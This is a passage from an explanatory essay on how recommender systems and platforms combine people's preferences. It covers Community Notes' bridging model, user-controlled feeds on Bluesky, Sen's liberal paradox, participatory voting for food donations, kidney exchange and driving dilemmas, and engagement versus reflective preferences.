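This example leaves out an important detail. To avoid reading too much into a few ratings, the fitting procedure penalises large values, and it penalises i(n) five times as heavily as f(n). Laprevotte shows that a note with *k* ratings gets

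i(n) = r × k / (k + 8.97),

where r is how far its ratings exceed, on average, what the rest of the formula predicts. For note A, r is 0.45, so it needs 72 ratings to pass. The threshold is therefore also a test of how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other condition in a reconstruction of the main model. A third of them would pass if they kept receiving similar ratings, but many notes stop receiving ratings within a day. In late 2025 X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

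The formula also violates monotonicity, the condition that extra support should never hurt. Suppose a note's score is exactly at the 0.40 threshold, and a rater whose predicted rating without i(n) is 0.3 calls the note somewhat helpful, which counts as 0.5. That rating is only 0.2 above the prediction, so it pulls the score below the threshold.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that avoids this by comparing each note with earlier decisions. The rule publishes a note if, on eight measures of support and opposition, the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for a set number of notes that X has already published. Its safeguards include a veto based on notes that X has rejected. In a replay of about 857,000 notes, the rule published 75% of the notes that X had published and about 36,000 others. It published the notes they had in common a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. Raters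 chosen to represent the wider population of contributors judged the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X published.

### Polarising posts without notes

A bridging rule depends on finding the right divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, tested this on all the data up to March 2025, comprising 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They rebuilt X's model and estimated the political positions of accounts in 13 countries based on which members of parliament the accounts followed. They then checked whether the political position of a post's author predicts which side of the model's scale the post's notes fall on.

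Average accuracy was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale, and 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members on the other. The model therefore captures the main political divide in each country fairly well, although X developed it in the United States. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also reflects attitudes towards elites.

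Because the model captures these divides, it leaves many polarising posts without notes. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the model attributes the difference to viewpoint. With the baseline of 0.3 from the example above, i(n) is only 0.2, whether the note is true or false.

Of the notes that called a post misleading, X published 12.0% and rejected 2.8%, and the other 85.2% never got a clear result. The published share was lower for notes about elections:

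| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. These figures do not show how many of the unpublished election notes were accurate, so lower accuracy may explain part of the gap. But accurate notes can also go unpublished. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes how a false claim that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in Los Angeles went viral in June 2026. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but X published none of them because raters could not agree.

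Divisions other than left and right also matter. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted a version of the model with two scales to 213 million ratings. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most division on it. Adding the second scale would not by itself get the most divisive of these notes published, because their general helpfulness is low in both versions of the model. But it would show that people at one end of the scale support them, which the current model records only as weak appeal. This supports Blair and colleagues' argument that a single division misses important disagreements.

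### The designers' reply

The designers of Community Notes accept that some accurate notes will not appear. Baxter and colleagues argue that a note's purpose is to inform people with different views, so a correct note that one side rejects has limited use. Showing such a note could make readers think the programme is biased and trust other notes less. They add that most notes concern polarising political topics, but opponents can often agree on concrete facts, for example that a video of a bombing is two years old. They also think polarisation can improve quality, because a note has to be better to win over both sides.

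The data partly support them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 65% of posts with proposed notes were political, and X published thousands of notes on divisive subjects. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. A programme that sided with the majority more often might lose that trust.

But the reply assumes that if raters reject a note, other readers won't learn from it either. Raters are volunteers, while a post's readers may include many undecided people who could still find a note useful even if it divides the raters. The Los Angeles case also shows that opponents do not always agree on facts that anyone can check.

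How much this matters depends on what else the platform does. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest combining notes with professional fact-checking. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it uses notes instead of relying on outside fact-checkers. If a platform has no other way to correct false claims, a post stays as it was when opposed groups don't agree on a note.

### Who writes and rates the notes

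Bridging also needs enough people on each side to rate each note. By June 2026, 1.41 million people had written or rated at least one note on X, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. About 605,000 take part in a given month, but only about 40,000 write notes. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of the notes rated helpful.

New authors are also less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still active a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

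One possible reason is that most people never see their notes published. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared writers whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that the first group's notes were much more likely to be published. Publication raised the estimated chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so the effect could be large or absent.

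A shortage of raters affects some languages more than others. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% worldwide. After they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. Of the languages they compared, only Hindi stayed below the worldwide rate. More raters would help in languages that lack them, and probably also with the many notes that go unpublished only because few people have rated them. They would help less with notes that opposed groups have already rated and disagree about.

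X now lets AI systems write notes, though people still rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in data up to March 2026. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of these accounts now produce most of the notes rated helpful. The AI accounts make up for a shortage of writers but not of raters, and each additional note needs ratings from both sides.

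## The case for letting each user set their own feed

A platform can avoid much of the work of weighing users against each other by letting each user decide how their own feed is ranked. Jay Graber, as chief executive of the social network Bluesky, argued in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Traffic on Bluesky, an X competitor, is up 500% since the election* (2024) that people who have the tools to control their experience will have a better time.

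People also want different things from the same material, so no single setting suits everyone. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) point out that some users want to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others want to see the false claims their relatives see so they can discuss those claims with them.

### From buttons to third-party rankers

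The simplest controls, such as a "not interested" button, are part of the app. Meta's Threads also lets users build feeds from keywords and chosen profiles. Users can pin up to 128 of these feeds next to the default "For You" feed, according to EMARKETER's *Threads launches custom feeds, seeking boost amid Bluesky gains*. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users give the recommender instructions in plain language and compare the results of several audited algorithms side by side.

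Bluesky has let outsiders rank posts since 2023. Anyone can publish a custom feed, and anyone else can add it to their app. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server that the feed's creator has chosen. The server returns an ordered list of posts, and Bluesky displays them after applying its own moderation. Most custom feeds collect posts that contain certain keywords or hashtags, but some rank posts separately for each reader.

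Researchers call such third-party services *middleware*. Supporters hope that competition between these services will weaken the platforms' power over what people see, and make it harder for governments to suppress speech by pressuring a few companies. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who run custom feeds and two developers of feed-building tools. The feed creators are mostly unpaid hobbyists. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, said that donations no longer covered server costs.

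Users who pick a custom feed still accept someone else's judgement about what belongs in it. The creator of one academic feed told Zhou and colleagues that some people might object to posts about the bombing of hospitals, but kept the posts because they were medically relevant. Creators often act on feedback, but they make the final decision.

### Ranking by declared values

Other tools let users rank posts by the values they want to see. A Stanford team whose study found that X's feed favours posts at odds with users' values has built a Chrome extension that re-ranks posts by those values, according to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who include two members of that team, describe a method of this kind. It uses 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model scores each post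 from 0 to 6 on each value, and the user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The post's score is then

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉,

where each *v* is the post's score on a value and each *w* is the user's weight for it.

In their example, Jeanne sets caring to 1 and achievement to −1, and Jeff does the opposite. A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for everything else gets 6 points in Jeanne's feed and −6 in Jeff's. Another post, about a colleague who won an award for charity work, might score 4 for caring and 5 for achievement, which gives it −1 in Jeanne's feed. If she decides she wants to hear about colleagues' successes and moves achievement to 0.5, the post gets 6.5. The formula still trades values off against each other, but Jeanne sets the trade-offs herself.

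The language model's scores were slightly closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual's were, with a mean error of 0.95 points compared with 1.07. But the method only reorders posts that X has already selected. *Alexandria* (2025), an extension that offers a larger library of values, has the same limitation because it scrolls through the user's "For You" feed in the background, collects about 70 posts and sorts those.

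### How many people use the controls

Few Bluesky users have created a feed. In January 2026 Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds from about 42,000 creators, or roughly one in 800 of the accounts they found. Only 49,069 of the feeds had any likes, and the median among those was three. 121 feeds had more than 1,000 likes. Together the feeds had 1.32 million likes, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked any of them.

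Likes understate how much custom feeds are used, because people can read a feed without liking it, and Bluesky does not publish viewing figures. But custom feeds are also hard to find. Creators complained that newcomers did not know the feeds existed, and one said that Bluesky's feed directory showed new accounts the same top feeds as two years earlier. Bluesky's own Discover feed also had better data for a long time, because outside developers could not see clicks and views. In October 2025 Bluesky began telling developers how users interact with posts in their feeds.

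While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised "For You" feed became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Apparently, many people who look for an alternative still want software to work out what they like.

People who rarely use a feed's settings may still be unhappy with the default. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described lingering on posts, liking them or following accounts to steer their recommendations. Twelve said they had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests.

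Effort is part of the problem, as *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found in a ten-day trial with 15 YouTube Shorts users. Participants were split into two groups, and both could tell a browser extension what they wanted to see more or less of. One group had to open the settings and start each adjustment themselves. For the other group, the extension asked short questions during browsing, suggested new preferences, and regularly adjusted the feed by imitating the viewing behaviour of someone with those preferences. It also inserted and removed videos directly.

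| | Users had to take the initiative | Extension prompted users |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to preferences, per person | 0.14 | 11.50 |
| Share of videos that users wanted to see | 20.3% | 49.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 21.0% | 58.7% |

The groups were tiny, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference in how often people changed their preferences is very large. The prompts also weaken the argument from autonomy, because the software influences which preferences a person states.

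### Do the controls change anything?

Stray and colleagues cite research showing that controls that do nothing may still raise users' satisfaction, and that users can fail to notice even large effects of real controls. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore used blind tests, in which 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. Participants picked the value-ranked version 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

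In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several recognised it 61.5% of the time. Among people who could use all 19 sliders, the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with X's order. The feeds were therefore different from X's but not necessarily better, since a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero. The experiments did not test whether people would keep using the sliders.

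Some evidence on long-term use comes from Paper Skygest, a Bluesky feed that shows each user research posts from the accounts they follow. Greenwood and Garg (2026) report in *Paper Skygest* that the feed averaged 1,029 users a day over its first six months. About half of the users they studied hardly came back after the first week. The others were using it almost as much after 16 weeks as in their second week.

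Among 796 people who already liked research posts, the share of their likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points in the week after they first opened the feed. There was no control group, so some of that rise could reflect a growing interest in research that led them to open the feed. Still, a choice of feeds seems to give a minority of users something they value.

### Sen's liberal paradox

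User choice is harder to defend when people care about each other's feeds. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1970), studies the general problem and proves a theorem now known as the liberal paradox. The theorem concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings of the options into a group preference without cycles. No such rule can satisfy *minimal liberalism* together with two of Arrow's conditions, universal domain and unanimity. Minimal liberalism means that at least two people each decide a personal matter, which is a pair of options that the group must order as that person does. The theorem does not assume Arrow's independence condition.

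Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more.

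Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, and Prude prefers nobody, so "nobody" must beat "Prude". The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it is likewise Lewd's, and Lewd prefers to read it, so "Lewd" must beat "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by unanimity "Prude" must beat "Lewd". Each option loses to another, so the group has no best choice.

Here is a version with feeds. Rosa thinks a conspiracy channel is dangerous and wants nobody to see it. She would still rather see it herself than have Tom see it, because Tom believes it. Tom wants them both to see it, but cares more about converting Rosa than about watching it himself. Since a channel does not run out of copies, there are four possible outcomes:

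| Who sees the channel | Rosa's ranking | Tom's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1st | 4th |
| Only Rosa | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Tom | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both | 4th | 1st |

If they control their own feeds, Rosa blocks the channel and Tom follows it. Each does better this way whatever the other does, but both end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. To give them the outcome they both prefer, the platform would have to show Rosa the channel she blocked and hide it from Tom, who follows it.

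The conflict depends on people having strong preferences about each other's feeds. If Rosa and Tom each cared more about their own feed than about the other's, they would not both prefer the swap.

### Should rights come first?

A defender of user choice can accept the theorem and give up unanimity. On this view, people have a right to decide what they read, and other people's preferences count only where that right doesn't settle the matter. Rosa and Tom agree on the swap only because each wants to control what the other sees, which is a poor reason to override either person's own choice.

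The case for a right to set one's own feed is stronger in large groups. Suppose 100 members of a religious minority each gain one unit of utility from posts about their faith, and a million other users each lose 0.001 from knowing that those posts are in someone's feed. The total loss of 1,000 outweighs the total gain of 100, so a utilitarian recommender would remove the posts. Few people would accept this result, even if the numbers were accurate.

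Rosa and Tom could also make a deal. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a blog post about the philosopher G. A. Cohen's discussion of Sen, describes a version in which Prude and Lewd agree that Prude will read the book. If people freely choose not to use a right, the outcome is not necessarily illiberal. But Rosa and Tom would each gain by breaking the agreement, and the platform could enforce it only by monitoring and restricting their feeds. Millions of users also could not negotiate such deals.

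Rights are a good answer to people who merely disapprove of what others read, but a weaker one where there is a risk of harm. In the earlier example of bomb-making instructions, the person who wants them kept out of other people's feeds also has an interest in their own safety. Users can also harm themselves. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder should refuse to show that person dieting videos they have asked for.

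Bluesky moderates the posts in every custom feed, whoever ranks them. This leaves ranking to individuals, but the choice of what to remove is still made for everyone. Moderation also does little about harm that builds up from many choices that are each harmless. Ziv Epstein, who led the Stanford team's study, warns that feeds ranked by users' own values could do little more than echo their tastes.

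### Creators and defaults

User choice can leave people worse off even when nobody cares what others see. In the earlier example with eight users and two creators, free choice gives everyone their favourite, and P2 leaves for lack of an audience. User u could prevent this by accepting a slightly worse feed, but has no personal reason to do so.

The order of posts affects how much attention each creator gets, whatever feeds people choose. Paper Skygest sorts posts only by date, but users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never rose above fifth place. Some of this gap may arise because people open the feed just after a friend has posted. Users can choose feeds that help small creators, such as a Bluesky feed that shows only accounts below a certain number of followers, but nothing guarantees that enough people will.

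The platform also has to choose a default for people who never open the settings. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Meta's date-ordered option was hard to find and switched back to the personalised feed whenever the user closed the app, a design since challenged under EU law. A better design would remember the user's choice, but the platform would still have to pick a ranking rule for people who have not made one, who are probably most users, based on the evidence from Bluesky.

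## The case for letting affected people vote on the rule

Some decisions cannot be left to personal settings. A carload of surplus bread can go to only one food pantry, and a kidney to only one patient, so a system that allocates them needs one rule for everyone. Some researchers argue that the people affected by this rule should vote on it, rather than designers choosing it alone.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) argue in *WeBuildAI* that people are more likely to trust a rule they helped make, and that they know things about their own needs that designers don't. They add that software requires exact weights and thresholds, and that people who share the same principles often disagree about these. In Boston, for example, developers wrote software to set school start times that would reduce racial disparities. The software didn't account for other things that mattered to residents, and the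 city dropped it after local opposition.

People can't vote on every delivery of food, so Lee and colleagues train a model of each person's priorities and let the models vote. In SCRUF-D, the software agents that vote represent fairness goals rather than individual people.

### Voting on food deliveries

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to charities. Employees called dispatchers decide where each donation goes, and on a busy day each handles over 100. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so charities in poorer areas then get less.

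Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from charities, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented charities that differed on eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since the last donation. A program used the answers to build a model of how much weight the person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed the study, ten chose the model to represent them and five chose their own rule.

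When a donation arrives, each model ranks the eligible charities, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others, so each group has a fixed share of 100 votes. In an invented example with three charities, A is close by, B is large, and C is far away in a poor neighbourhood. For simplicity, everyone in a group has the same ranking.

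| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46 | A | B | C |
| Charities | 24 | C | B | A |
| Volunteers | 19 | C | A | B |
| Donors | 11 | C | B | A |

With two points for a first choice and one for a second, A gets 2 × 46 + 19 = 111 points, B gets 46 + 24 + 11 = 81, and C gets 2 × 54 = 108. A wins because the employees put C last, even though C has 54 of the 100 first-choice votes. If each group had 25 votes, C would win with 150 points to 75 each for A and B.

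Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and tolerates errors in the models. The system lists the top twelve charities and how each group ranked them, and a dispatcher makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the system's first choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per charity (out of 100) | 68 | 42 |
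| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more equal distribution is weak evidence for voting, because picking charities at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. The poverty figures are better evidence, because the vote favoured poorer neighbourhoods without longer drives, while the dispatchers' choices roughly matched the mix of charities in the area, as random choices would. But no one compared the vote with a formula written by the employees or researchers alone, which might have done as well.

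The replay also could not show whether charities would have accepted the food or volunteers would have delivered it. Lee and colleagues built the tool into the non-profit's own software and named a field trial as their next step. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page mentions work on bringing the method to more organisations. Researchers have also used the participants' models as data, including 18 in the simulations for *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024).

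### Who gets a vote, and how much it counts

The vote shares in the example are real. Lee and colleagues got them by asking 15 participants how much influence each group should have and averaging the answers. Thirteen gave employees the largest share because employees run the service and know the most about it. Nearly all the participants, including the donors themselves, gave donors the smallest share or tied them for smallest.

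This was a reasonable way to set the shares, but the researchers first had to choose the participants, and no voting rule can decide who its own first voters should be. Each participant had an equal say in the average, so the shares depended on whom the researchers had recruited.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them, that the non-profit had no contact details for them, and that charity staff could speak for them. The first reason is weak because people can have views about who needs food most without knowing how deliveries work. Charity staff may also have interests of their own, such as a steady supply for their organisation. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and planned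 to recruit recipients and more people from minorities.

Participants said the process made them trust the algorithm and the non-profit more, though one volunteer lost some trust in the non-profit after learning that its employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food. The participants had spent hours building the system, so their reactions don't show how people without a vote would see it.

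### Does the model vote as the person would?

Fourteen participants answered 50 new comparisons to test their models. The learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average, but the figure ranged from 56% to 94%. The participants' own scoring rules predicted 78% on average.

People can judge whether a model represents them by more than how well it predicts their answers. One charity manager chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. An employee chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. Her written rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of charities, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. The way people are asked can therefore change what they vote for, even when they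 answer honestly both times.

Lee and colleagues addressed this problem by showing participants both models, going through the cases where the models disagreed, and letting each person choose. This is a good safeguard, but eight people left the study early without making this choice, and the final system still counted their learned models' votes.

### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps in which each donor gives to another donor's patient. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but sometimes several sets tie. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two type B patients each have a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so one type B patient has to wait.

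In many kidney exchanges, a committee sets weights that give some patients priority. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) calls this process in the US national exchange opaque and ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried using the public's judgements instead.

They first asked 100 online survey workers which characteristics a policy on allocating kidneys should and should not consider. Eighty said it should consider age, and ten said it should not. For behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, the numbers were 53 and 5, and for general health, 44 and 9. The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to name it.

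Another 289 workers then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These three traits gave eight profiles, and every worker compared all 28 pairs. The young, healthy light drinker won 94.0% of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

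Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the standard model for learning from comparisons. If one profile's score is nine times another's, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring profile 90% of the time. Because every worker compared every pair, the scores rank the profiles in the same order as a Borda count would. The survey was therefore in effect an election among patient profiles. The top profile scored 1, the next 0.236 and the last 0.003.

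The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

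Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, object to treating such scores as values. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the scores with equally spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. This answers the objection as long as the scores only break ties, but not if they could justify giving up two transplants for one. Freedman and colleagues ruled out such trades because the survey had not asked about them.

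It is harder to justify giving survey workers any say over real patients. They had no stake in the result and no medical advice, and many people would object to giving heavy drinkers a lower priority. Freedman and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and advise against using its scores in a real exchange. They say that patients, donors and medical staff should take part in any real version, but also that medical training does not obviously help in judging whether, say, it should matter that a patient has children. Letting people rule out characteristics such as race before the vote removes some prejudice, but the remaining characteristics can still introduce hidden bias.

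### Voting on driving dilemmas

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the idea to many more voters. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. The groups differ in things like age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices.

For each visitor, Noothigattu and colleagues trained a model that scores an outcome as a weighted sum of its 23 features. A car could not run 1.3 million models in a split second, so they averaged the weights into one model in advance. In an emergency, the software would choose the outcome with the highest score.

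They proved that under this averaged model, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under the Borda count, Copeland's rule and most other common voting rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks further into which rules suit this approach. The method is still not neutral, because the result depends on first choosing an average. In this model, the average gives more weight to people whose answers follow a more consistent pattern.

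In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the outcome, but this doesn't show that the individual models are right. In a simulation with invented voters, models trained on 30 answers per person led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and models trained on 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time. Visitors to Moral Machine gave fewer answers than in either simulated case, about 14 each.

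Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of the error cancels out across so many people, and that later techniques improve each model by using everyone's data. This works for random mistakes, but not for those that many visitors share, such as reacting to a cartoon figure's job. The researchers accept that a car perhaps should not consider sex or profession at all, and that the dilemmas leave out how likely each person is to die. They would use the vote only when no technical solution exists and the law does not settle the matter, and designers could add ethical principles that override it.

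Their program, like the kidney study, was a proof of concept. They point to the food project as a better-informed application because its voters knew the service and many answered up to 100 comparisons.

### Protecting minorities

Averaging people's weights can shut out a minority completely, as *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) showed for two groups of voters. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative based on proportionality, under which a group with 40% of the voters should agree with the system's order on at least 40% of pairs over time.

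Suppose that 60% of voters want large charities first, 40% want small ones first, and neither group cares about distance. The average weight on size is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the system always puts the larger charity first, and the minority is overruled on every pair.

Baharav and colleagues instead treat each person's weights as a direction, like an arrow on a map. The *angular mean* is the direction that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrow. In the example the two groups' arrows are 180° apart, so the angular mean lies 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If the charities' features are spread evenly in all directions, the share of pairs on which a group agrees with the system is

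1 − angle / 180°.

This gives the majority 60% and the minority 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that under this assumption the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share.

The new rule in this example also has a drawback. It gives size a weight of 0.31 and distance a weight of 0.95, so it satisfies both groups partly by sorting charities by distance, which neither group cares about. Whether it puts near or distant charities first is arbitrary. A minority that cares strongly about size might reasonably want a better rule.

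Baharav and colleagues tested several rules on models of 19 people from the food project, 137 Moral Machine visitors and 404 people from a newer kidney survey. With the full data, people's priorities were similar enough that all the rules gave almost the same results and everyone got their share. But one person's share among 404 is tiny, and the worst-off person in the kidney data agreed with the system on about a third of pairs, less than the half a random order would give.

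To create more disagreement, they kept only the two features that divided people most. In the table, 1 means that the worst-off person gets exactly their share.

| Data | Average | Angular mean | Borda count | Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The last rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, fills the list from the top. Each time it places a Borda winner, it reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to that win, so others have more say over the next place. Of the rules compared here, it protects minorities best, but it needs a new vote for each list. A fixed formula is easier to explain because the same weights apply to every case.

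*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a related example from public budgeting. Members of a citizens' committee divide points among areas of need, and the points become settings in a voting algorithm that allocates money to projects in proportion to support.

### Designing recommenders with users and creators

These methods let people vote on weights, but researchers still choose the factors, the questions and the voting rule. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that people should share in those decisions too. They object that companies usually involve users in recommender design only as test subjects, for example by measuring their clicks on two versions of a feed, while the company decides what counts as an improvement.

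Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish four levels of participation. In *consultation*, designers ask people for their opinions. *Involvement* gives people some chance to contribute to decisions, and *participation* lets them guide the design and help set the agenda. In *co-production*, they have an equal say over the project's goals and results. At this last level, a music service's listeners and artists would help decide what data the recommender uses, which songs qualify, how to measure success and whether to launch it. They could also conclude that the service doesn't need a recommender. The researchers criticise projects that hold a single workshop to get comments on a finished design and call it participation.

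Their proposal is mostly a plan for future work. They expect it to start with small systems, such as one an artists' collective sets up to help buyers find its members' work, because no design team could represent all the users of a global platform. They also acknowledge that even specialists find evaluation metrics hard to interpret, so participants would need new tools and explanations before they could judge whether a system works.

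The proposal has no rule for settling disagreements that remain after listeners and artists have discussed them. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that participants agree on which goals take priority, and say that the details will depend on the case. A voting rule would provide a way to decide when they can't agree. Stray and colleagues also list how to resolve such trade-offs as an open problem for recommenders.

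A project could combine the two approaches by having participants choose the factors and the voting rule before their models vote on individual cases. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests something similar for AI systems built from models that different people contribute. Each model could rank the options, and the Borda count could combine the rankings, as in the food project. But the researchers assembled and ran their test systems themselves, and they say they have not put collective governance into practice.

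## Whether clicks and ratings are the right thing to aggregate

The approaches described so far combine different kinds of information about people: engagement, ratings, answers to comparisons, and the values people declare with sliders like those Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested. These inputs can conflict even for one person. For example, someone may watch a quarrel to the end and then say they would rather not have seen it.

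Economists have usually trusted choices (revealed preferences) more than answers to questions (stated preferences). Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, attribute this to concerns that answers may not predict what people do and may depend on things like what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. Supporters of engagement ranking also trust choices more, while critics reply that people often choose things they do not want.

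### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

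Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. A session works as follows:

1. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* on average. It also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
2. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing but still cost *W*.
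3. With probability *p*, an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, even if the reflective self wants to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Here is an example with invented numbers, where *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1:

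| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

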